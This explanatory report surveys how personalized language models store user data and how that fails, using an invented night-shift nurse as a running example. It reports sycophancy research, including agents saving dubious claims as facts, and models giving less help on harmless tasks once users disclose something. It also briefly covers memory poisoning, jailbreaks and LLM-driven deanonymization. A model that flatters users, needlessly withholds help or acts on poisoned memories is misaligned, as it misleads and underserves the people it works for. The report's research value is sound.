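# Keeping Personalized Language Models Safe: Defences from Data Collection to Deployment

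## What personalized language models are and how they become unsafe

A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt. It has no information about the user unless someone supplies it, so two people who ask the same question will usually get similar answers. A personalized language model also has information about the user, so a diabetic and a marathon runner who both ask for a dinner idea get different suggestions. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2025) defines such a model as one whose response depends on both the query and data about the user. That data can include attributes such as age and occupation, earlier conversations, documents the person wrote, and ratings.

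Memory of this kind is now common. *PromptPET* (Yang and Iqbal, 2026) finds it in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in web browsers with built-in agents, and in agents that run tasks on a user's computer. Some services let people export what one assistant has stored about them and import it into another.

### Four places to keep a fact about someone

A hospital nurse, invented for this example, talks to an assistant most days. He works nights, likes short answers in clinical language and often asks about drug doses. He also bet heavily on football for four years, stopped two years ago, and is still paying off the debt. A developer who wants the assistant to take this information into account can put it in four places.

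The simplest way to personalize a model is with a profile, a short description that the software pastes into the prompt ahead of the question. It can be a list of fields or a few sentences, and either the user writes it or a model condenses it from past activity. The nurse's profile might read: "night-shift nurse, wants brief technical answers, recovering from a gambling problem." The model receives the whole profile whether he asks about insulin or flights to Lisbon.

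A memory store can hold far more than would fit in a prompt. Software saves notes or passages from past conversations and searches them for the few relevant to a new question, usually by converting the question and notes into lists of numbers and picking the closest matches. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The nurse's store might contain several hundred notes, including one from the evening he asked how to block himself from betting sites. The software should leave that note out when he asks about insulin and retrieve it when he asks about consolidating his debts, but a poor search could miss it.

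Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Meets Safety*, a survey of the field, put both forms into one formula:

y = LLM(x, U, M)

Here x is the current prompt, U is the profile (a compact description of the user), M is the memory (a record of earlier exchanges), and y is the answer, which depends on all three. The line between U and M is blurry in practice, since many systems rewrite the profile from memory. The model is the same for every user. When U and M are both empty, it becomes the stateless baseline, which is the natural comparison for measuring how personalization affects safety.

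The third place is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output:

θ_u = θ + Δθ_u

θ stands for the weights of the shared model and Δθ_u for the changes that come from training on user u's data, so the nurse's model is the common model plus a correction of his own. A full copy for every user would cost far too much to store. Developers therefore freeze the shared weights and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, often with a method called LoRA. Liu and colleagues separate designs with one adapter per user from designs in which everyone shares a single adapter and the system feeds in some marker of who is asking. Sharing saves storage, but it usually means sending personal data to a central provider.

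An adapter trained on the nurse's chats would probably learn his clinical shorthand, and it might also learn about his betting. The adapter wouldn't store this as text that someone could find and delete. Luo and colleagues describe user information in this form as entangled with the weights, which makes it harder to isolate, control or remove.

The last place is a reward. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts the model so that its answers earn higher scores. Normally a single reward model, fitted to the judgments of many people, supplies the scores for everyone, and minority tastes disappear into the average. The personalized version gives each user a separate score r_u(x, y), an estimate of how much user u would value answer y to prompt x. Training then maximizes the average of

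r_u(x, y) − β log [π_u(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_u(y | x) is the probability that the personal model gives answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a fixed reference model. The second term penalizes the personal model for drifting from the reference, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a small β the user's taste wins.

A reward reflects the nurse's history very indirectly. If he gives low ratings to every answer that mentions his debts, the fitted reward gives such answers low scores. Training then removes warnings he may need, even though the word "gambling" appears nowhere in the reward.

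### What products actually use

Profiles and retrieved memories are the main methods of personalization. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, written mostly when the user gave a strong cue, and became a background process that draws on many past chats. The 2026 version gives users a readable summary they can correct. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memories as separate text topics and searches old chats by RAG, and memory is on by default for individual plans. Google's Gemini fetches material from Gmail, Google Photos and other apps that the user has chosen to connect. Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that one person's emails and photos can exceed even a million-token prompt by orders of magnitude, so the system has to select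 what to include.

Luo and colleagues reach the same conclusion about consumer agents. Prompting dominates, usually combined with retrieval, while fine-tuning is "marginalized" and reinforcement learning for individual users is almost absent. Their main case is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and keeps preferences in a plain text file, USER.md. By April 7, 2026, it had used 20 trillion tokens through the model marketplace OpenRouter, almost three times as many as the next application. The survey's reasons are mostly practical. Anyone can correct a text file, whereas training a model for each user is expensive, embeds private data in the weights and has not produced clearly better results. Companies may be using per-user weights without disclosing it, but the public evidence shows them mainly in research.

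Training still matters for products because personal data can reach the weights that all users share. Venkatachary writes that Google trains on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to produce answers, but not directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves on the setting that allows it.

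### How personalization fails

Private data can leak at several points. A profile or memory travels to the provider with the prompt, and Yang and Iqbal stress that the model must receive the text in readable form to answer it. Removing names and other identifiers does not fully protect users. When they ran a profiler on redacted prompts, it still recovered an average of 1.93 labels per query from a taxonomy that advertisers use to sort people by interest. The model itself can also leak private data, either in an answer that mentions it or through an attack that works out whether a person's data was in the training set.

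Personalization can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Luo and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a user's data, even harmless data, may gradually weaken a model's safety training. Memories can have a similar effect without any training, when innocent facts make a harmful request look justified (intent legitimation).

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 13 models and finds that personalization adds irrelevant personal details, narrows the range of answers and makes models agree with the user more. It can also lower accuracy on benchmarks. User profiles, which many products rely on, were the main cause. Having the model review its own answer removed superficial mentions of the profile but did not undo the deeper shift towards the user's views.

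Attackers can also tamper with memory by inserting a false preference into USER.md or a vector database. This technique, called memory poisoning, can influence answers for months. Memories can also be false without an attacker. Venkatachary gives the example of a receipt for heavy metal tickets, bought as a brother's birthday present, from which Gemini might conclude that the buyer likes heavy metal. Similarly, if the nurse asks about a patient's opioid dependence, the assistant could treat it as the nurse's own. Even correct memories can influence answers where they don't belong, which is called cross-domain leakage. For example, a user's fondness for coffee shops might dominate the itinerary for a trip to Australia.

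Finally, an answer that is safe for most people can harm a particular user. The table lists the stages where a developer can stop each failure.

| Failure | What it could look like for the nurse | Where to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data leaks | His gambling history appears in an answer on a shared ward computer | When choosing what to collect; in storage and deletion; in training, by limiting what one person's data can change |
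| Refusals weaken | An adapter trained on his chats complies with requests that the shared model declines | During fine-tuning; when memories enter the prompt; in a final check on the output |
| The model flatters him | It agrees that his new betting system is different | When feedback becomes a training signal; when the profile enters the prompt |
| Someone tampers with memory | A web page plants a note that he wants betting tips | When software writes to memory; before an agent acts on what it retrieves |
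| An acceptable answer harms him | He gets a fair, accurate comparison of spread-betting accounts | At the moment of answering, by weighing his circumstances |

Tests before release and monitoring afterwards apply to every row, as a second chance to catch what the earlier stages let through.

### Safe for everyone and safe for this user

The last row needs a different notion of safety from the one most tests use. Those tests assess a prompt and an answer, (x, y), and give the same verdict whoever asked, so bomb-making instructions fail for everybody. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on conversational recommender systems, objects that this treats safety as a property of the whole population, when a horror film or a non-halal dish may be unsuitable for one person because of age, culture or past trauma. User-conditional safety is assessed on (x, y, u), where u is the person's circumstances, according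 to how the answer would affect that person.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) gave an early formal definition of a user-specifically unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group of users. One example is a response to a question about how much zolpidem, a sleeping pill, would be dangerous to take. The answer simply informs most people but could feed suicidal thoughts in someone with depression. Another is carrying out an instruction to a shopping agent to buy beer, which is routine unless the user has an alcohol use disorder. The 18 models tested, now long out of date, refused only 18.6% of such requests on average.

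Their benchmark treats refusal as the only safe response, which seems too narrow. If the nurse asks about spread betting, a frank answer that mentions his history probably helps him more than a refusal that sends him to a search engine. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) allows for such an answer by defining safety as how safe advice is for an individual who acts on it, given that person's circumstances and vulnerabilities.

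They also measured how much the two notions differ. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered health and finance questions modelled on Reddit posts, with no information about who was asking. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of hypothetical clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another model, o3, rated each answer's safety on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a specific profile. Answers that scored 5 ("safe") for the generic user scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the same answers were rated for highly vulnerable users. For users with medium vulnerability, scores dropped by about a point for health answers and barely changed for finance answers.

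The researchers did not check the judge against human experts on any scale, and they caution that the exact numbers depend on the judge's instructions. Scores for low-vulnerability users held steady or rose, so the judge was not penalizing every profile, and the pattern appeared for all three models in both domains. These results count against the suspicion that the judge marks answers down simply because a profile mentions hardship. The nurse would probably count as highly vulnerable on questions about money and much less so on questions about medicines, so one label per person is not enough.

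Personalization can raise user-conditional safety by supplying the missing u. Luo and colleagues cite the PENGUIN benchmark, where adding user context improved safety scores by 43.2%. The same context can lower safety by the universal standard, because it changes what the model treats as a reasonable request. An assistant that remembers the debts may steer the nurse away from a betting app. But if the profile includes "nurse", the assistant may also assume that a question about overdose thresholds is work-related and answer more freely than it would answer a stranger.

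Personal context sometimes makes a model more cautious on harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents that received no biography, a generic biography, or a biography that disclosed a mental health condition. Personal context often lowered scores on harmless tasks, so users who disclosed something could get less help with ordinary work. It also gave only weak protection against a jailbreak, which is text meant to break down a model's refusals. When a jailbreak was added to harmful requests, DeepSeek 3.2 scored above 83% for harm in all three conditions.

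A model can only take account of circumstances it has on record, and privacy protections limit what it records. Claude does not store topics such as health unless users opt in. Anthropic does not mention gambling, but a past gambling problem plausibly counts as health. If the nurse never opts in and later asks about opening a trading account, he may get the answer a stranger would get. His history is then less likely to leak, but the assistant is also less likely to detect that the answer could hurt him. Even when users turn memory off, OpenAI's ChatGPT may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

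## Choosing what to collect and remember about a user

The choice of what to store about a user determines much of the risk and much of the value of personalization. A fact that the software never stores cannot leak or distort later answers, but it cannot improve them either. The usual principle is data minimization, which *FSFM* (2026), a framework for forgetting in agent memory, describes as collecting and storing only the personal data strictly necessary for a given purpose. This works well for an online pharmacy, which needs an address to deliver a parcel, but less well for a general assistant, because almost any fact could help with whatever the user asks next.

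A more workable test is to name the future answers that would be worse without the fact. The nurse's night shifts affect advice about sleep, meals and appointments, and his preference for short clinical answers affects nearly every answer. The name of his hospital would improve very few answers and make him much easier to identify. His gambling history is harder to judge because it matters only for some questions about money, but for those it may matter more than anything else in his profile.

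Once a fact passes that test, the developer still has to ask whether the user stated it, how sensitive it is, who approves it, how to word it and when it should expire.

### Stated facts, inferences and sensitive data

The nurse may tell the software that he works nights, or the software may infer it from the messages he sends at four in the morning. He may not know that the software has made an inference, and inferences are more likely to be wrong than stated facts. For example, software might wrongly infer that someone who buys heavy metal tickets for a brother likes heavy metal.

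The nurse's work makes this kind of mistake especially likely, since most of his questions about drugs concern other people. A sensible rule would be for the system to infer nothing about his health from a question about a dose. His chats may also contain details about patients, who have not agreed to have them collected or remembered. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* classifies real memories and gives data about people other than the user a separate label.

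European law has stricter rules for some kinds of personal information than for others. Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing special categories of this data, including health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. For ordinary personal data, consent is only one of several legal grounds, so a company may be able to save the fact that a user works night shifts without asking. Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that California's privacy act counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so the law can regulate a system's guesses about someone as well as that person's own words.

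The legal categories don't cover everything a user would want to protect. The nurse's gambling history may count as health data, but his debt does not, even though it could easily reveal the gambling. Garimella's labels are more specific and include addiction, financial distress, immigration status and domestic violence. They also cover the risk that a single memory identifies someone.

### What ChatGPT saved about its users

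*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about its users. The researchers recruited 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who obtained their chat histories through their GDPR right of access and donated them. These files record each time ChatGPT called the internal tool that writes memories. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people and traced each one to the message that triggered it.

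Only 84 of those messages, or 4%, contained a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT had created memories from the other 96% without being asked. A keyword search can miss a request phrased unusually, but a much larger audit found nearly the same figure. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using a search that covered several languages and allowed for misspellings. It found no explicit request behind over 95% of the memories.

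GPT-4o then labelled the 2,050 entries, finding personal data as defined by the GDPR in 28% and special-category data in 7%. Health was the most common sensitive subject, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. These labels are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries. The 28% may also be too low legally, because even a harmless-looking note attached to someone's account relates to an identifiable person.

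OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. That is hard to reconcile with the audit, in which seven per cent of the 2,050 entries, or about 143, were sensitive. Even if all 84 requests to remember something had concerned sensitive subjects, about 60 sensitive entries would remain that no user had asked for. OpenAI's current help page warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

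The researchers also looked for psychological insights, statements about what a person wants, feels, believes or intends, and found them in 52% of entries. Human annotators agreed with the model much more often here, 93% of the time. Desires were the most common, appearing in 73% of the psychological entries. Some entries were mundane, but others recorded details that no list of legal categories would fully catch, such as a fear of failure in career decisions or that a user found marijuana helpful for slowing down.

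Most of the memories were faithful to what users had written. On average, 84% of the words in a memory appeared in the user's history, though only 47% appeared in the message that triggered it. A GPT-4o judge rated 77% of memories as directly stated or paraphrased and 14% as logical inferences. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%, although some of those came from uploaded files that the judge could not see. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess about music, but inferring a trait from a question in this way would be far more serious in a conversation about illness.

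Zaman and Hoque report something similar with health, where ChatGPT's memory selectively condensed passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. The memory can then store a week of bad sleep as a permanent fact about the person.

Both audits examined the system that wrote separate notes, which OpenAI used before its June 2026 upgrade, so the 96% figure describes that older design. The background process OpenAI now uses relies even less on users' requests.

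### Rewriting the question before it is sent

Dash and colleagues also propose a user-side tool called Attribution Shield. It uses a smaller open model to predict, from the query and the conversation so far, the memory that ChatGPT would write. If the predicted memory contains sensitive information, the tool warns the user and suggests a way to ask for the same thing without attributing that information to them. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

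To build it, the researchers had GPT-4o produce reference rewordings, then either fine-tuned open models on about 87 examples from five users or put ten examples in the prompt. The best model's predicted memories scored about 0.7 for similarity to the real ones, where 1 means the same meaning. When the researchers used the predictor to simulate ChatGPT saving something from every query, the share of memories with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

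The test of the rewordings used only about 36 queries. GPT-4o judged that the fine-tuned version attributed less to the user than the original in 94.4% of cases, and the prompted version in all of them. Two of the researchers put the figures at 100% for the fine-tuned version and 95.8% for the prompted one. They also judged the answers still useful for 87% of the fine-tuned rewordings and 91% of the prompted ones.

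These results support the claim that the new wording is less personal, but they don't establish that ChatGPT would save less, because nobody tested what its memory system would save from the reworded queries. The request for bands like Nirvana also contained no statement about the user, and ChatGPT still inferred one. The usefulness result is limited too, because personal context seems to have mattered little for this set of questions. Without the conversation, the original queries produced answers about as similar to the real ones as the rewordings did. Personal context would matter for the nurse. Asking "How do people combine gambling debts into one loan?" protects him, but ChatGPT can't then tailor its answer to his situation.

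### Who approves a memory

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three ways for software to decide what to store. Fixed rules, such as summarizing every few turns, are predictable but ignore context. Many agents instead give the model a tool for writing notes and let it decide when to write one. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the model to manage memory, which can produce better strategies but costs much more. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on when models should forget, describes ChatGPT as extracting memories at each turn and Claude as doing so at the end of a session. Waiting until the end at least gives the software a chance to catch anything the user has taken back.

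In all of these designs, the software selects what to save. The alternatives are to ask the user to confirm each proposed memory, or to save only what the user requests.

Automatic saving is the most convenient option and remembers the most. It can also keep useful details that nobody would have thought to ask it to save. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a woman who asked which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT added a fifth based on lab results the woman had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. OpenAI's internal tests also favour the automatic approach. OpenAI put factual recall for the saved notes of 2024 at 41.5%. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall was 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, while accuracy about facts that change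 over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1% between those two years.

Saving memories only on request gives the user the most control, but it also loses the most recall. In the data from Dash and colleagues, this rule would have kept 84 of the 2,050 memories. Only 25 participants ever made a request, so 40 of the 65 people with memories would have had none. People would probably ask more often if they knew that nothing would be saved otherwise, but the nurse is unlikely to say "please remember that I had a gambling problem" on the evening when he most needs help. OpenAI's 41.5% probably overstates how well this option would work, because most of the older notes were also saved automatically.

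Confirmation falls between the two, but it interrupts users. The conversations that produced those 2,050 memories contained 22,971 exchanges, so a prompt for every memory would have appeared about once in eleven exchanges. Many users would soon tap "yes" without reading. If the software asked only about special-category data, the rate would fall to roughly one in 160. That seems tolerable, and users would be asked where European law is most likely to require explicit consent. But this requires a classifier that recognizes sensitive notes, and GPT-4o's 74% agreement with humans suggests that classifiers can't yet do this reliably. Recall would depend on how often people accept, which can't be determined from these audits.

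For the nurse, it seems best for the assistant to save his stated preferences automatically, ask before saving his gambling history or debt, and never save details about patients. The confirmation prompt could itself reveal sensitive information, for example if "Shall I remember that you are recovering from a gambling problem?" appeared on a shared ward computer.

### How wording changes later answers

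Approval is not enough if the software then writes the note badly. It can record a user's opinion as fact in the memory file, which will be used in every later chat. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PASB, a benchmark that measures what it calls persistent sycophancy, in which an agent accepts a dubious claim from the user, writes it down, and relies on it in a new conversation.

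Each task begins with a five-turn chat in which the user makes the claim. The researchers then wipe the conversation and ask three neutral questions in a new chat, so the agent can retain the claim only through notes it chose to write. In one task, the user insists that discarding belongings is never right and promotes a keep-everything method named Sentimental Archiving. The agent saves this as a preference. When the user later asks for a decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method, the agent tells the clients to catalogue every item.

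The benchmark has 100 base claims. Fifty come from forum disputes about personal conduct, 32 concern preferences, and 18 test whether a claim spreads to an unrelated domain. Each claim appears in four forms: a passing opinion, a signed note, a background fact and a repeatable procedure. Each form is introduced on four schedules, from all at once to fragments mixed with small talk, which makes 1,600 tasks. The researchers ran these tasks with sixteen models on two agent frameworks, OpenClaw and a similar open-source system called Hermes-Agent.

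Another model, Kimi-K2.6, scored each later answer from 1 to 5 on whether it sided with the claim, used it in its reasoning, treated it as fact, and stretched it beyond its original scope. A run failed a measure if any of its three answers scored 3 or higher on it. The main result, downstream failure, is the average failure rate over the four measures. Kimi-K2.6's scores were within one point of the human labels on 88% of answers in a sample of 50 tasks.

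Downstream failure was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. The second rate is so high because the later questions can themselves invite agreement, especially when they return to the same personal dispute. The comparison was not randomized, since the agents chose what to save, and a persuasive claim might both get saved and sway later answers. But failure was still 28.4 points higher with a saved claim among runs of the same task, and 25.3 points higher within the same pairing of model and framework, so most of the gap is probably due to the saved claim.

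In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, by turning it into a stable preference, a fact or a procedure. This rose to 75.2% in runs where the agent had agreed in the first chat to remember or apply the claim. In 25.0% of runs, the note dropped the attribution, so that "the user said X" became "X". For example, one user called bankruptcy a strategic "reset button". An OpenClaw agent recorded this as part of the user's business background and philosophy, and its later answers got the worst score on all four measures.

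Phrasing also affected what the agents saved. Under Hermes-Agent, they stored 74% of claims that looked like signed notes but only 23% of opinions. Under OpenClaw, they stored 77% of procedures and 7% of opinions. If the nurse says that his new betting system seems promising, the remark may well not be saved after the chat ends. If he writes it out as a weekly staking plan, the agent is much more likely to keep it. A change of subject gave limited protection against saved claims, since the failure rate in those tasks was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

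#### Newer models

Newer models did much better overall. Under Hermes-Agent, the downstream failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. Across four model families, the latest models saved the claim in 10.1% to 29.6% of runs, depending on the model and framework, compared with 18.4% to 62.1% for earlier models.

A saved note still made a large difference. The newest models failed 40.8% of the time with the note and 16.8% without it, compared with 75.9% and 47.3% for their predecessors. The gap in percentage points shrank slightly, but the ratio grew from 1.6 to 2.4. These models have become better at resisting a dubious claim in conversation, so memory accounts for a larger share of the remaining failures. The framework also mattered. GLM-5.1 failed 69.6% of the time under Hermes-Agent and 20.7% under OpenClaw, while MiniMax-M2.7 did far worse under OpenClaw, so developers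 can't assume that a safe model will stay safe with any memory software.

#### Four attempts to fix it

The researchers tried four mitigations, all on MiniMax-M3. In the first, the user took the claim back in conversation. In the second, the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note. In the third, the researchers told the agent to treat every note as unverified. In the fourth, they gave the agent a weak or strong warning before it could save anything. The table shows downstream failure before and after each mitigation. The starting points differ because the first three rows cover follow-up questions in the same domain, while the last two cover all tasks.

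| Mitigation | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| User retracts the claim in conversation | 36.3% → 33.6% | 37.9% → 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to edit the stored note | 36.3% → 30.3% | 37.9% → 31.6% |
| Agent treats every note as unverified | 36.3% → 27.8% | 37.9% → 29.4% |
| Weak warning against saving | 35.3% → 33.6% | 36.5% → 34.3% |
| Strong instruction against saving | 35.3% → 29.3% | 36.5% → 29.9% |

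Retraction did little, presumably because the note often remained afterwards. Editing worked better, even though about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two turns of editing requests. Perhaps the agents wrote a correction beside the claim and took it into account in later chats. The strong instruction cut the save rate from 22.8% to 14.2% under Hermes-Agent and from 23.6% to 13.9% under OpenClaw. Failure fell to about the level of runs that had saved nothing, 30.0% and 32.6%.

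The improvements look small partly because MiniMax-M3 rarely saved the claim, which left little excess failure to remove. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved it in 72.8% of runs under Hermes-Agent and would have been a harder test. Treating all notes as unverified had the largest effect on same-domain questions, but it acts when the agent reads memory, and it applies equally to notes about the nurse's night shifts and notes about his betting theories. Mao and colleagues did not measure how much useful personalization any of the four defences removed. Until someone does, the safer lesson is that a note should keep the speaker, the date and the degree of certainty.

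### When a memory should expire

Even an accurate note can become false over time. The simplest remedy is to give each note a time-to-live, which *AMV-L* (2026), a paper on managing agent memory, describes as an expiration time after which the system deletes the item. Using the same period for every note works badly, though, because a ninety-day limit would keep a note about a head cold too long and delete one about a penicillin allergy much too soon.

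*Fortunate Recall* (2026) sorts personal facts into categories and gives each category its own decay rate and rules for when a new fact replaces an old one. The paper warns that keeping facts about health or finances too long could cause real harm. It also acknowledges that its decay rates rest on assumptions about how people's lives change, which may not hold across cultures. It proposes adapting the rates to each user, but this has not yet been validated.

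The best evidence on whether discarding old notes makes an assistant worse comes from agents' records of past tasks rather than facts about users. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, capped an agent's store of past attempts at simulated household tasks and discarded the entries that scored lowest on features such as age, use and redundancy. On clean data, this did not reduce task success. When 75% of new entries were junk, the share of relevant items among the top five results fell from 20.2% to 12.4% with unlimited memory, but only from 16.9% to 16.6% with selective memory. This is encouraging for managing clutter, but forgetting a user's allergy could be dangerous even if the system rarely needs that fact, whereas a rarely used record of a household task is safe to drop. Rules for keeping personal facts therefore need to consider the harm of forgetting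 them as well as how often the system uses them.

For the nurse, the decisions might come out like this:

| Fact | Whether to save it | Wording | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| His job | Save automatically | "Says he is a hospital nurse; not verified" | Review after a year |
| Night shifts | Save automatically | "Said in December 2026 that he works nights" | Six months, or when he mentions a new rota |
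| Short clinical answers | Save automatically | "Asked for brief answers in clinical language" | When he asks for something else |
| Questions about drug doses | Do not save | None | None |
| Past gambling | Ask first | "Said he stopped betting in 2024; wants this considered in advice about money" | Keep until he removes it, with a yearly reminder |
| Debt | Ask first | "Said in December 2026 that he was repaying a debt" | Six months |

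The gambling note gives the year he stopped because "stopped two years ago" would become outdated. It also records the purpose he agreed to, which the software can use to decide to leave the note out of a conversation about insulin.

### What users can see and change

No set of rules will get every memory right, so users need a way to inspect what the system remembers. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users ask the assistant what it remembers, correct that information, or switch memory off. Some users can also return to the older list of individual notes. ChatGPT may list sources below an answer that draws on personal context, and the user can open a source chat or mark it as irrelevant. A temporary chat creates no memories, and the user can choose at the start whether it may use existing ones. A parent or guardian can manage the supported controls for a linked teen account.

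These controls can do less than their names suggest. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but leaves the original source in place. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Full deletion takes further steps. The list of sources may not show everything that shaped an answer, and the memory summary may omit details that ChatGPT can use. If the nurse's summary doesn't mention gambling, ChatGPT may still have a record of it.

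Controls also do little for someone who misunderstands what memory is. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) interviewed ChatGPT users, some of whom thought of memory as a temporary buffer for one conversation and others as an extension of the training data. Anyone in the first group has no reason to open the settings page. The participants wanted detailed control over their data at every stage. Interviews with users of AI companions in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) suggest that this control has several layers. For example, the nurse might be happy for an assistant to store his history but not want it to raise the subject unprompted.

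The law supports some of these wishes. Loomba and Leong note that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and up to date, and that both the GDPR and California's privacy act give people a right to have errors corrected. They add that these duties are easier to apply to saved memories than to facts absorbed into a model's weights, because saved memories usually sit in storage that a company can search, much like a customer database. The GDPR's right of access can also reveal more than a settings page does. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study used it to obtain the underlying records, including the exact message that led ChatGPT to save each memory.

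## Protecting and deleting personal data

Once an assistant has stored a fact about the nurse, three kinds of people who shouldn't know it might learn it. Staff at the provider, or anyone who breaks into its servers, could read his prompts and stored memories. Other users could see the fact if the system mixes up accounts or trains one model on everybody's chats. Someone who can only send questions to a model could try to work out whose data was used to train it.

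A defence against one of these people may not protect against the others. In their survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out that a company can release a model with a strong mathematical privacy guarantee while the staff who trained it still have the raw records. The table sorts the main methods by whom they protect against.

| Method | Protects mainly against | What stays exposed |
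|---|---|---|
| Replacing names before a prompt leaves the device | The provider | Details the software misses, and the rest of the story |
| Running the model on the user's own device | The provider | Requests passed to a cloud model, and visible actions such as bookings |
| Confidential computing, which processes data in sealed hardware | The provider and whoever runs its servers | The type and timing of operations |
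| Federated training, in which devices send model updates instead of data | The provider | The combined update and the finished model |
| Differential privacy, which adds noise during training | Other users and people probing the model | The raw data, to whoever runs the training |

### Replacing names and putting them back

*A General Pseudonymization Framework for Cloud-Based LLMs* (2025) divides this method into detecting private details, generating substitutes and swapping them in. The method then restores the original details in the model's answer. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) presents a version that runs entirely on the user's side. Suppose the nurse types, "I'm Daniel Price, 555-0142. Write to Marlow Finance and ask for a lower rate on my loan."

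1. A program on his device finds the name, phone number and company, and labels each by type.
2. It creates a key for this session from a master key that never leaves the device.
3. It encrypts the digits of the phone number into other digits in the same layout. For the name and the company, the key picks realistic substitutes from a list, and the program records each pair in a local vault.
4. The cloud model receives a request from "Peter Lang" about "Harcourt Credit" and drafts the letter.
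5. The program decrypts the phone number, looks up the names in the vault and restores the originals.

Encrypting each date separately scrambles the order of the dates, so the program can instead shift every date in a document, including the stated date of "today", by the same number of days. In a test on 97 documents, dates that the model calculated were correct 97.9% of the time with this method and never with separate encryption.

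On 664 requests from the PUPA dataset, the share of private values that reached the provider fell from 95.1% to 27.0%, while the requests kept 95% of their words. On 1,000 documents from another dataset, 2.9% of private values reached the provider. Elmahallawy and colleagues attribute the remaining exposure to details the detector missed, so the private details in PUPA were probably harder to detect. Methods that had a local model rewrite the whole prompt leaked much less but lost much more of the request. One leaked 6.5% of values and kept 62% of the words, while another leaked 0.2% and kept 13%.

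Substitutes can also change the answer. If the nurse asks which debt charities have an office in his town, replacing the town with a made-up one produces a useless list. *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (2025) tries to choose pseudonyms that don't change the answer. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) finds that the value of a sensitive detail depends heavily on what the user wants and on the other details that appear with it. A fixed list of things to hide will therefore often be wrong.

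Long-term memory makes this harder. *Veil-Then-Reveal* uses new substitutes in every session so that the provider can't link them, but this also stops it from building a consistent memory of the nurse's lender. MemPrivacy, a system that Lin and colleagues describe, instead stores typed placeholders in the cloud memory and keeps the list of real values on the device.

Hiding sensitive values in memory can reduce the number of tasks a model completes. Lin and colleagues report that, in a test of 287 cases, masking these values in retrieved notes cut disclosure from 13.9% to zero, but also cut task completion from 20.2% to 5.2%. Removing only the shared cues that let a model connect separate notes was a better compromise. It reduced disclosure to 5.6% and kept completion at 19.2%, although the model refused about twice as often.

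Even perfect replacement of names and other identifiers doesn't make a person anonymous, because the remaining details can still identify them. There may be only one night-shift nurse in a given town who bet on football for four years and stopped in 2024. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents identify the people behind anonymous film ratings from the Netflix Prize, a classic re-identification test. With the sparsest data, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. The agents also traced redacted conversations with AI systems to specific people by checking details against public sources. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) matched pseudonymous accounts across datasets. At a setting where 90% of proposed matches were correct, its method found up to 68%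 of the true matches, while the best method without a language model found almost none. Replacing identifiers is still worth doing because it keeps phone numbers and account details out of the provider's logs.

### Keeping the data on the device or in sealed hardware

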